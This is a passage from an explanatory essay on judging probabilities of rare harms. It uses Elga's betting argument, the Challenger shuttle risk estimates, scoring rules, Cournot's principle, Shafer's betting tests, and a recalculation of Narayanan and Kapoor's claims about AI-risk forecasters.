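Alexander's third case gets its 50% from the hidden labels, which make the two outcomes interchangeable in a way that "accident" and "no accident" aren't. If a bettor who knew nothing about industrial plants gave each 50%, the opposite side of the owner's bet would seem to have an expected value of $475,000. Alexander accepts 50% for anyone with no knowledge at all, even about whether AI could destroy the world, but replies that people always know something. The bettor certainly knows that most plants get through most years safely, so their probability of an accident should be well below 50%, though that knowledge doesn't determine whether it should be 1% or 10%.

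### Elga's two bets

Elga argues against ranges by considering two bets on some statement H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, while Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone who knows about both bets in advance must accept or refuse A, and then immediately do the same for B. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person who cares only about money, and whose opinion of H stays the same throughout, won't refuse both.

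People with a single credence in H never refuse both bets, because Bet A is favourable if that credence is below 60% and Bet B is favourable if it is above 40%. But someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80% may consider each bet optional and refuse both.

The person betting on the plant can face the same problem. Suppose that right after the owner's offer, an insurer offers the opposite bet on slightly better terms, so that the bettor pays $40,000 after a safe year and receives $1,010,000 after an accident.

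| Course of action | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept only the owner's bet | $39,500 | −$55,000 | −$55,000 |
| Accept only the insurer's bet | −$29,500 | $65,000 | −$29,500 |
| Accept both | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the bettor applies the worst-case rule to each offer separately, they refuse both and pass up a certain $10,000.

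Elga considers and rejects several repairs. The bettor could act on the midpoint of the range, here 5.5%, but would make the same choices as someone with a single credence of 5.5%, so the range would serve no purpose. Another proposal is that refusing one bet narrows the range, so that the bettor then wants the other. Elga objects that by the same reasoning someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

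Refusing Bet B might instead be irrational only if one has already refused Bet A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Refusing Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she has already refused Bet A or was never offered it, so he thinks refusing can't be irrational in one case and acceptable in the other.

Elga originally listed the worst-case rule among those that allow a person to refuse both bets. Critics, including Jake Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise credences forbids refusing both. Elga acknowledged this in his 2012 *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

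Looking ahead can solve the problem in the plant example. A bettor who expects both offers can compare all four courses of action, and accepting both has the highest minimum expected value. They will also want to follow through, because once they hold the owner's bet, accepting the insurer's guarantees them $10,000, while declining it leaves them with a gamble whose expected value could be as low as −$55,000. This avoids the difficulty about Sally, because holding the first bet changes the effect of accepting the second.

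Other defenders of ranges reject Elga's premise. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend rules that permit refusing both, and they argue that Chandler's preferred rule gives odd results in other decisions.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which number the bettor should use. He says that the same evidence may permit more than one precise credence. The engineer could keep 1% and the neighbour 10%, and they would still disagree about the owner's bet.

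### How a range responds to evidence

When new evidence arrives, each member of the imaginary committee updates by conditioning. Suppose the members are the three earlier bettors with different priors. Before the plant has any record, their credences in an accident in the next year run from 1% to 50%. After 24 safe years, they run from 0.8% to 6.8%. The evidence has narrowed the range, but someone following the worst-case rule will still refuse the owner's bet until the most pessimistic member would accept it, which happens after 44 safe years.

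If the set includes even one opinion that puts the accident rate at 10% with certainty, the top of the range can never fall below 10%. So someone who tries to represent complete ignorance by including every possible opinion will never learn anything from the record. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result and recommended less extreme sets for practical problems. To learn from the record, a bettor therefore has to exclude some opinions in advance, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a prior.

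Evidence can also make a range wider. The philosopher Roger White imagines a player who knows nothing about whether a statement is true. Someone who does know writes the statement and its denial on opposite sides of a fair coin, putting the true one on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the player's credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. If the player's credence in the statement runs from 0 to 100%, their credence in heads now does too. Seeing the denial would have had the same effect.

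Under the worst-case rule, the player would pay up to $50 for a $100 ticket on heads before looking at the coin, but nothing afterwards. They may therefore prefer not to look, even though looking is free. Defenders of ranges reply that people with different opinions of the statement would draw different conclusions from the coin. That explains why the range widens, but a wider range is still a strange reason to avoid information.

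### Insurance premiums

The owner's bet is like an insurance contract, so the worst-case rule implies that an insurer should charge more when the probability of a loss is unclear. An insurer with a credence of 3% would break even by selling the $1,050,000 ticket for $31,500, while one with a range of 1% to 10% would ask for at least $105,000.

In their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe aversion to unclear probabilities as ubiquitous in the real world. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues found it in questionnaire studies of actuaries and underwriters, who typically quoted higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was well established.

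A higher premium doesn't prove that an insurer lacks a single credence, because insurers sell many policies and the same error can affect all of them. Suppose one insurer covers 100 plants, each with an independent 3% chance of an accident in a year, so that its chance of eight or more accidents is about 1%. Another insurer thinks that all 100 plants share the same accident rate, which is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Its credence in an accident at any one plant is also 3%, but its chance of eight or more accidents is about 6%, so it has good reason to charge more even with a single credence.

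### Between the frequentist and the Bayesian

Defenders of ranges agree with frequentists that a short record can leave a question open, and that a bettor may reasonably decline to bet on either side until there is more data. They can also describe processes that frequentists have trouble describing. For example, the share of accident years at a plant might keep drifting between 2% and 5% without approaching a limit. Von Mises would say that an accident has no probability in such a series, but a range of 2% to 5% describes it well.

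In other respects they are closer to Bayesians. Their ranges are degrees of belief, so they can apply to one plant in one year, which von Mises would not have allowed. Each credence in the set also starts from a prior and changes by conditioning. So, unlike an upper confidence bound, the 6.8% at the top of the three-bettor range comes with no guarantee about how often the true rate will exceed it, and different committee members would have produced a different figure.

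## Whether a probability can be wrong

Suppose the plant's engineer puts the probability of an accident next year at 1%, and an accident happens that March. The engineer hasn't said anything false, because every probability except 0 and 1 is compatible with both an accident and a safe year. For the same reason, the neighbour who said 10% hasn't said anything false if the year passes safely.

Someone who calls a probability wrong can mean any of five things. The probability may be part of an incoherent set, meaning one that breaks the axioms of probability. It may have poor support from the evidence, differ from the physical chance, or belong to a miscalibrated set of forecasts. It may also be inaccurate, meaning far from what happened, as a 1% probability of an accident is when the accident happens. Philosophers disagree about which of these are errors.

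### The Space Shuttle estimates

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The programme's previous 24 flights had all returned safely. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew on a single flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

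The New York Times (2005) reported that officials had regularly quoted a figure of 1 in 100,000 before the accident. The newspaper compared this figure with an airline industry estimate of one disaster in 2 million flights.

### Incoherence and poor support

Feynman reports that managers also gave 1 in 100,000 for a failure of the main engines. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that NASA's experts gave the same figure for a failure of a solid rocket booster. If either failure would destroy the shuttle, the probability of losing it must be about 2 in 100,000 or more. Anyone who held all three figures was therefore incoherent and open to a Dutch book. But this manager could have removed the incoherence by doubling the overall figure, which would still have been 500 times lower than the engineers'.

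A more serious problem was that the managers' figure conflicted with the evidence. The range safety officer, responsible for safety at the launch site, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. Since each shuttle had two boosters, he doubled these rates to get the risk per flight. NASA officials objected that the record came from unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

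Others had raised the same problem before the accident. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a NASA study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40 in launch records, then replaced it with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. A review for the Air Force criticized the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". William Colglazier and Robert Weatherwax made a Bayesian estimate of about 1 in 35. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, a 1983 Air Force report also predicted one booster failure in every 35 shuttle launches, but Jones quotes the Air Force as finding a failure rate of around one in a hundred in the boosters' track record. Either figure is at least 1,000 times the managers' estimate.

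The shuttle's own flights also provided evidence. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The beam was not designed to crack at all, so there is no safety factor, even though the bridge has not collapsed. Kaplan later showed that a Bayesian analysis of the near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher probability of failure.

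On Williamson's account of evidential probability, this makes the managers' figure wrong, and it would have been wrong even if Challenger had landed safely.

### Mismatch with chance

A quarter of a century after the accident, NASA estimated the shuttle's early risks. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's latest risk model, which incorporated 30 years of experience, to the shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The study put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 10 by the time of Challenger, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). By 2011 the risk had fallen to 1 in 90. A newspaper report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gave slightly different early figures, 1 in 9 for the first nine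 flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

If these figures are close to the physical chances, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also wrong, by a factor of about ten. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports from the same study that software alone had a 1 in 600 risk of causing a loss on the first flight. That is more than 160 times the managers' figure for the whole shuttle, although Feynman had found the software checking to be of the highest quality.

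The shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told the newspaper that NASA now understood the real risk but "there was no way to know at the time". Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the real risk from what could have been known then. They removed what NASA had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and ran the comparison again. Just before the 25th flight, in January 1986, the retrospective risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given at the time. A careful analyst might therefore have said 1 in 50, with good support from the evidence, when by this reckoning the chance was about 1 in 10.

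It is less clear that 1 in 10 was the chance. The figure comes from a model built with knowledge of how both shuttles were lost, and it describes a typical early flight. Challenger took off in much colder weather than any earlier flight, with seals that stiffen in the cold. Given the exact state of the seals that morning, the chance of a loss may have been close to 1. Someone who believes in chance must decide how much of this detail to include before saying what the chance was. De Finetti would say that the model's figure is only NASA's improved opinion.

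### Miscalibration

At 1 in 100,000 per flight, the managers' forecasts for 25 flights add up to 0.00025 expected losses. At 1 in 100, the engineers' forecasts add up to 0.25. One shuttle was lost, so neither set was calibrated, but no forecaster who gave every flight the same small probability could have expected the total to match the number of losses exactly over so few flights.

The complete record is more informative. NASA's *The Space Shuttle* gives 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Two ended in disaster (Challenger's, and Columbia's in 2003), a rate of about 1.5%. Over 135 flights, the engineers' figure of 1% implies an average of 1.35 losses, and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 implies 0.00135. If every flight had a 1% risk, the chance of two or more losses would be 39%. At the managers' figure, it would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

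Ramsey thought calibration was the right standard for judging habits of forming opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a person who sees that a toadstool is yellow and concludes that it is unwholesome. Ramsey held that it would generally be best for this person's confidence to equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard applies to the habit, not to the opinion about any single toadstool. For the managers, the habit might be "trust engineering judgment over launch records", and one could test it on every programme where NASA had followed it.

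### Which faults count as errors

| Fault | Who counts it as an error |
|---|---|
| Incoherence | Every position, when the numbers express someone's opinions |
| Poor support from the evidence | Williamson; also Jaynes, who held that people with the same information should agree |
| Mismatch with chance | Popper and Lewis; von Mises would compare the number with a long-run frequency, and only for a series |
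| Miscalibration | Frequentists, Dawid and Höltgen, over many forecasts |
| Inaccuracy | Everyone can measure it, but a single bad score may be bad luck |

De Finetti counted only incoherence as an error of logic. He held that a probability statement is neither true nor false. "There will be an accident at the plant next year" will turn out to be true or false, but "The probability of an accident is 3%" expresses the speaker's uncertainty, and he thought no fact about the world corresponded to it.

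People can still misreport their uncertainty. Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's perfection and keep its funding, or that they may have sincerely believed it and hardly talked to their own engineers. In the first case, a manager who said "I put it at 1 in 100,000" was misstating his own opinion, which de Finetti could also condemn, while in the second he was reporting his opinion truthfully.

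A sincere manager's beliefs could even have been coherent. Suppose his prior was equivalent to an imaginary record of one loss in 100,000 flights, or Beta(1, 99,999). After 24 safe flights and the loss of Challenger, his credence in a loss on the next flight would be 2/100,025, or about 1 in 50,000. He would have updated correctly and still think the shuttle was extremely safe. De Finetti would ask him whether that prior had ever been his considered opinion, but would not find a contradiction in it.

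The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that extreme subjectivism lacks "an analogue of truth". Its example is someone who is certain that the sentence they are reading rules the universe. Some subjectivists add the requirement that anything possible must get a probability above zero. This forbids certainty that the sentence rules the universe, but it also forbids a credence of zero and allows one of 99.9%. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is above zero, so it meets the requirement too.

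De Finetti did have a partial substitute for truth, because opinions can be closer to or further from what happens. He showed that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer whatever happens. The person in the earlier Dutch book had credences of 3% in "accident" and 95% in "no accident". Adding one percentage point to each gives a coherent pair, 4% and 96%. Each pair's score is the sum of its squared distances from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If there is an accident, the old pair scores 1.8434 and the new one 1.8432. If there isn't, they score 0.0034 and 0.0032. The new pair is closer in both cases, so this person could have known before the year began that the old credences were not the best available. Neither of two coherent opinions, such as the engineer's and the neighbour's, is guaranteed to be closer, so comparing them has to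 wait for the outcome.

### Two scoring rules

The squared distance is the basis of the Brier score, named after the American weather forecaster Glenn Brier. For a forecast p of a single event, with y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the worst possible score is 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 if the forecaster was certain and right, and becomes more negative as that probability falls.

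| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.01 | −2.3 | −0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | −0.010 |
| 0.001% | 0.99998 | 0.0000000001 | −11.5 | −0.00001 |

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report their real credence. A NASA engineer with a credence of 1% expects a log score of −0.056 from saying 1%, and −0.115 from repeating the managers' 0.001%. With the Brier score, the engineer's expected penalty is only slightly lower for saying 1% (0.0099) than for saying 0.001% (0.0100).

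This small difference makes the Brier score a poor way to compare forecasts of rare harms. Over the first 25 shuttle flights, the engineers' total Brier score is 0.983 and the managers' is 1.000, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1,000. Their total log scores are −4.8 and −11.5.

The Brier score and the log score give different weight to different bets. Imagine a large number of bets like the plant owner's, with break-even probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A forecaster will sometimes accept a bet that loses or turn down one that would have won, and the average cost of these mistakes is proportional to the Brier score. Forecasts of 1% and 0.001% lead to different decisions only when the break-even probability lies between them, which is true of about one bet in a hundred. Both forecasters would accept the owner's bet. With the $20 million penalty considered earlier,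 which lowers the break-even probability to about 0.25%, the forecaster who said 1% would refuse. The log score gives much more weight to bets of this kind, with a small prize and an enormous possible loss.

A drawback of the log score is that a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Someone who thinks forecasters sometimes say "zero" carelessly may prefer the Brier score for that reason. For rare harms, though, a score ought to detect carelessness about the difference between zero and 1%.

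### Cournot's principle

Scores rank forecasters against each other, but they don't set a point at which a forecast is bad enough to abandon. A rule for this goes back to the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who argued in 1843 that events of very small probability do not happen. His example was a heavy cone balancing on its point. In its modern form, Cournot's principle is that people should reject a theory if an event named in advance happens after the theory gave it a tiny probability. Kolmogorov included a version of the principle in his 1933 book to connect his axioms with observation.

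The event must be named in advance because every detailed result is improbable. Any particular sequence of 100 heads and tails has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so one could always point to the sequence that came up and "reject" a fair coin. The shuttle managers gave a loss on the 25th flight a probability of 1 in 100,000, but nobody had picked out that flight in advance. A loss at some point in the first 25 flights had a probability of 1 in 4,000 by their figure, but one could object that the accident itself determined the number 25. A loss in the first 1,000 flights is an event that anyone might have named in 1981. It had a probability of 1% by the managers' figure, and it happened on the 25th flight. The engineers' figure gave a loss in the first 25 flights a probability of 22%, so the accident is no reason to reject their figure.

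NASA had grounds to reject an earlier probability, from the Apollo moon programme, because it was too pessimistic. Jones recounts that an analysis put the chance of success below 5%, and that NASA's administrator stopped such work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Apollo then landed astronauts on the moon in six out of seven attempts. NASA was right to reject the low figure, but it drew the broader conclusion that calculating failure rates was a mistake. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain the error more narrowly. The analysts had used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for each part instead of average ones, which made the calculated failure rate for the whole spacecraft far too high.

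Cournot's principle doesn't specify how small a probability must be to count as practically impossible. Émile Borel, a later French mathematician, suggested that people can ignore a probability of one in a million in ordinary life, while many statisticians reject a hypothesis at one in twenty. The principle also doesn't help to test moderate probabilities. One year at the plant can't lead anyone to reject the neighbour's 10%, because neither an accident nor a year without one would be improbable enough. An accident would count against the engineer's 1% only by a lenient standard such as one in twenty. De Finetti thought that no result could strictly refute a probabilistic theory.

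### Testing by betting

The statistician Glenn Shafer has proposed a test that measures how badly a forecaster is doing, with no fixed cutoff for rejecting the forecasts. The forecaster states probabilities, and a sceptic may bet at the odds they imply. The sceptic starts with $1 and can never go into debt. The richer the sceptic becomes, the stronger the evidence against the forecaster.

At the managers' prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the shuttle is lost costs $0.00001, and one that pays $1 if it returns costs $0.99999. Suppose the sceptic believes the engineers and, before each flight, spends 1% of her money on "lost" tickets and 99% on "returns" tickets. If the shuttle returns, she has about 99% of what she had before (0.99/0.99999). If it is lost, she has 1,000 times as much as before (0.01/0.00001). Starting with $1, she has about $0.79 after 24 safe flights and about $786 after the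 loss of Challenger.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 how unlikely such a gain is if the forecaster's probabilities are correct. Every ticket then has an expected value equal to its price, so the sceptic's expected wealth stays at $1 whatever she buys. If she had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, she could plan to stop there, and her expected wealth would be above $1. So her chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. In general, this is Ville's inequality:

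probability of ever multiplying the stake by k or more ≤ 1/k

For the shuttle, k is 786, so the sceptic had at most a 0.13% chance of ever doing so well if the managers were right. This limit holds even if she looks at the results after every flight and stops whenever she likes. In a conventional test, someone who keeps collecting data until the result looks significant will reject true hypotheses far too often. The forecaster can also give different flights different probabilities, so the test works for a plant whose engineer changes the figure after each inspection.

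Ville developed this idea while criticising von Mises, whose collectives excluded only betting systems based on choosing when to bet, known as place selections. He showed that for any list of place selections, some sequence passes them all but still allows a bettor to grow rich by varying the stakes.

The sceptic's wealth can also be calculated from log scores. The engineers' total log score for the 25 flights is 6.67 higher than the managers', and e^6.67 is about 786. This is also the probability of the record under the engineers' figure divided by its probability under the managers' figure, a ratio that Bayesians would combine with a prior. Someone who began 99.9% sure of the managers' figure, and gave the remaining 0.1% to the engineers', would still be 56% sure of the managers' figure after the accident.

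The result also depends on the sceptic's strategy, which she must choose before she knows the outcomes. These are the results of betting on other probabilities at the managers' prices:

| Sceptic bets as if the risk is | Wealth after 24 safe flights | Wealth after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.98 | $98 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.79 | $786 |
| 1 in 35 | $0.50 | $1,425 |
| 1 in 10 | $0.08 | $798 |
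| 1 in 3 | $0.00006 | $1.98 |

A sceptic who expected a loss every third flight would have lost nearly everything before the accident and finished with less than $2. Her result is no evidence that the managers were right, because she only tested them against a bad rival forecast. A more cautious sceptic could divide the dollar among several strategies. If she put $0.20 on each row of the table, she would finish with about $620.

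The estimate of 1 in 35 was written down in 1983, so it didn't depend on hindsight, as a critic could suspect 1 in 100 does. Nobody placed these bets, but a sceptic who started with a fresh dollar at the beginning of 1984, after nine flights, and bet on 1 in 35 would have finished with about $1,850.

Forecasters who give ranges are harder to test by betting. Someone who puts the chance of an accident at the plant between 1% and 10% will sell tickets on an accident only for at least 10% of the payout, so a sceptic who buys them can't expect to profit unless accidents happen more than 10% of the time. If the range runs from 0 to 100%, the forecaster offers no bet that could win anyone money, and no record of accidents can count against the forecast.

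### What the loss of Challenger cannot settle

The betting test gives strong evidence against 1 in 100,000 but almost none about which higher figure was right. The sceptics who bet on 1 in 100 (the engineers' figure) and 1 in 10 (NASA's retrospective figure) finished within 2% of each other, even though those probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

The plant's engineer and its neighbour also gave these two figures. Suppose the neighbour had been betting on 10% at the engineer's prices since the plant opened. After 24 safe years, $1 would have shrunk to $0.10. An accident in the 25th year would bring it back to $1.02, so the full record would barely favour either figure, although each person would have had reason to feel vindicated at some point.

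The observed frequency after Challenger, 1 in 25 or 4%, may also misstate the risk. *Using Bayesian Estimation to Quantify the Risks of Spaceflight* warns that such calculations can overestimate the probability of failure when there have been few flights, and gives the period after Challenger as an example. The share of flights lost had fallen to 1.5% by the end, which seems to support this. But 4% is an underestimate if the retrospective figure of 1 in 10 is right. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix. The risk also rose at times. According to Benjamin and colleagues, it increased by about 80% when NASA changed how it applied foam to the external tank in order to stop using Freon. The 1.5% is therefore an average over versions of the shuttle with rather different risks.

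Judging forecasts by a single accident also favors the most alarming one. Someone who had given a 90% probability of disaster before every launch would get a Brier score of 0.01 on the 25th flight, far better than the engineers' 0.98. Over all 25 flights, however, that person's scores would total 19.45, while the engineers' would total less than 1.

A safe outcome has the opposite effect. Feynman compared NASA's reliance on its successful flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Suppose two people watch someone load one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spin the cylinder and pull the trigger. One says the probability that it will fire is 1 in 6, and the other says 1 in 100,000. Five times out of six the gun doesn't fire, and the second person then gets the better score under either scoring rule.

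## What a record can show about rare harms

The two people arguing about the revolver could test it by firing at a sandbag, spinning the cylinder before each pull. Seventeen silent pulls in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if the probability of a shot were 1 in 6. Ruling out a probability of 1 in 100,000 by the same standard would take about 300,000 silent pulls in a row. A plant or a reactor is harder to test, because each trial takes a year and each failure does real damage.

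### How many cases it takes

The upper confidence bound after n cases without an event is about 3/n, so ruling out a probability of p takes about 3/p such cases. That means 300 cases for 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 300,000 for 1 in 100,000.

The cases in a record have to be comparable and independent. One year at 300 similar plants is as informative as 300 years at one plant that never changes. But if all 300 plants use the same faulty valve, they are closer to one case than to 300.

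Often the question is which of two rates is right. Suppose an inspector knows that the rate is either 0.1% or 1%. In 630 cases, the lower rate produces an average of 0.6 events and the higher rate 6.3. An inspector who settles on 1% after three or more events, and on 0.1% otherwise, will be wrong no more than about 5% of the time, whichever rate is true. Rates that are closer together need more cases:

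| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed | Average number of events at each rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 630 | 0.6 and 6.3 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,700 | 17 and 34 |
| 4% and 5% | 4,600 | 184 and 230 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100,000 | 1.7 million | 17 and 34 |

The second and fourth rows need the same number of events, but the fourth needs a thousand times as many cases to get them. The third row matters most for the owner's bet, because the break-even probability of 4.76% lies between 4% and 5%. That row needs 4,600 years of operation, which is longer than any single plant will run.

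Forecasters can do this arithmetic before any data arrive, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking whether the expected amount of data could distinguish between two forecasts. Its simulations use between 2,000 and 20,000 bins, each of which either contains an earthquake or doesn't, with a true probability of 0.001. At that rate, 5,000 bins contain five earthquakes on average. By the method in the table, telling 0.001 from 0.002 would take about 17,000 bins.

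### Quiet years and accidents

A record reveals overestimates and underestimates in different ways. Suppose the plant's true accident rate is 1% a year, the neighbour says 10% and a manager says 0.1%. After 29 years without an accident, the neighbour's figure is hard to defend, because a plant with a 10% rate would have less than a 5% chance of going that long without one. The real plant has a 75% chance of doing so, and if it does, the neighbour's mistake becomes clear without anyone being hurt.

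A year without an accident is slightly more likely if the annual risk is the manager's 0.1% than if it is 1%, so quiet years never count against the manager's figure. A century of them would favour it by about 2.5 to 1. One accident would favour 1% by ten to one, but even at a 1% annual risk, it takes 69 years before an accident is more likely than not. A bettor who trusted the manager would lose $1,000,000 when that accident happened.

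Forecasters who revise their figures provide a little more evidence of whether they are calibrated. *Calibrated probability forecast sequences and measure-valued martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) develops a test for a series of forecasts about the same event. If the forecasts are calibrated, the revisions should average zero, because a forecaster who expects to say 2% next month should already be saying 2%. This test is also slow for rare harms. An engineer who starts the year with a 3% forecast of an accident that year will lower the figure by about a quarter of a percentage point after each quiet month and raise it to 100% if an accident happens. If the engineer is perfectly calibrated, the revisions average zero over many years, but in 97% of years every one is downward.

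The choice of scoring rule also affects how heavily different mistakes are penalized. A forecast of zero for an event that then happens permanently ruins a logarithmic score but may do little harm to a Brier score. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event that happens 10% of the time. A forecaster who always says 0 gets an average penalty of 0.1, while one who always says 25% gets 0.1125, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible scores better.

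### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the much stronger claim that if a forecaster systematically exaggerates very small risks, no track record will reveal it.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probabilities of the events they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is therefore the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

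Both figures depend on an assumption in the set-up, which is that F and G forecast different sets of events. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from luck with events that have nothing to do with the dispute. If F's events include more near coin tosses, F will score worse for that reason alone. Writing ε for G's floor of 1%, F's average advantage is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score, which is tiny compared with this luck. (Their estimate also leaves out constants. With the constants included, the first figure comes to about two billion.)

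If F and G forecast the same events, the luck mostly cancels. They give identical forecasts, and get identical scores, whenever the true probability is 1% or more. The following recalculation for shared events is not in the essay. For an event with a true probability p below ε, F's expected lead in logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Averaged over all events, including those where the lead is zero, this comes to ε²/4. The variance of the lead comes almost entirely from the rare events that do happen. It is the average of p × ln²(p/ε), which is also ε²/4. After N forecasts, F is therefore ahead by Nε²/4 on average, with a standard deviation of (ε/2)√N. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

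N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

For the Brier score, the average lead is ε³/3 and its variance is ε⁴/3, so N = 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000. Both results come from treating the total lead as normally distributed, which is not quite right when so few rare events happen. Allowing for the lopsided distribution raises them to roughly 140,000 and 100,000.

About 10⁵ forecasts are therefore enough, not 10⁸ or 10¹². Of the 108,000 forecasts in the first calculation, only about 1,080 concern events with a true probability below 1%, and an examiner could ignore the rest. G's forecasts for those 1,080 events add up to 10.8 expected events and F's to about 5.4. Simply counting the events that occur has a fair chance of detecting this difference. The standard test for comparing two forecasters works the same way, by taking the difference between their scores on each event (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues,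 *Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015).

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about someone who overestimates one-in-a-million risks by orders of magnitude. If that person assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent risks of this kind, almost certainly none of them will happen, which is already good evidence against the 1% estimate.

Part of their argument still holds after the correction. A thousand resolved forecasts of rare events is still a lot, and someone who has only forecast elections may not have made any. The lower a forecaster's floor, the more forecasts it takes to detect. For a forecaster who never goes below 0.01%, it would take about 108,000 forecasts of events rarer than that. A good record on one kind of rare event also may not carry over to another, which is a separate objection in their essay.

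They also argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, because the logarithmic score can penalize underestimates so heavily. The best report under a proper score is actually the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% equally likely should report 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one, so their advice is roughly right in practice.

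### Judging forecasters only after disasters

These calculations fail if examiners look at forecasts only when something has gone wrong. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists were eventually acquitted in 2015. Lerch and colleagues use the case to introduce the "forecaster's dilemma", in which always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy because people check forecasts only after catastrophes.

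They demonstrate it with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. A second ignores it and always gives the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to it every time, on a scale where the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. These are their average squared errors over 10,000 cases:

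| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always gives the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. The same is true when the forecasters give full probability distributions and are graded by the logarithmic score.

Even well-meaning examiners can misjudge forecasts by reviewing them only after certain outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, and everyone then asks whether the forecast was good. On days when a shop sells out, demand will usually have been higher than predicted, even if the forecasts are calibrated. A manager who reviews only those days will conclude that the forecasts are too low and order too many strawberries.

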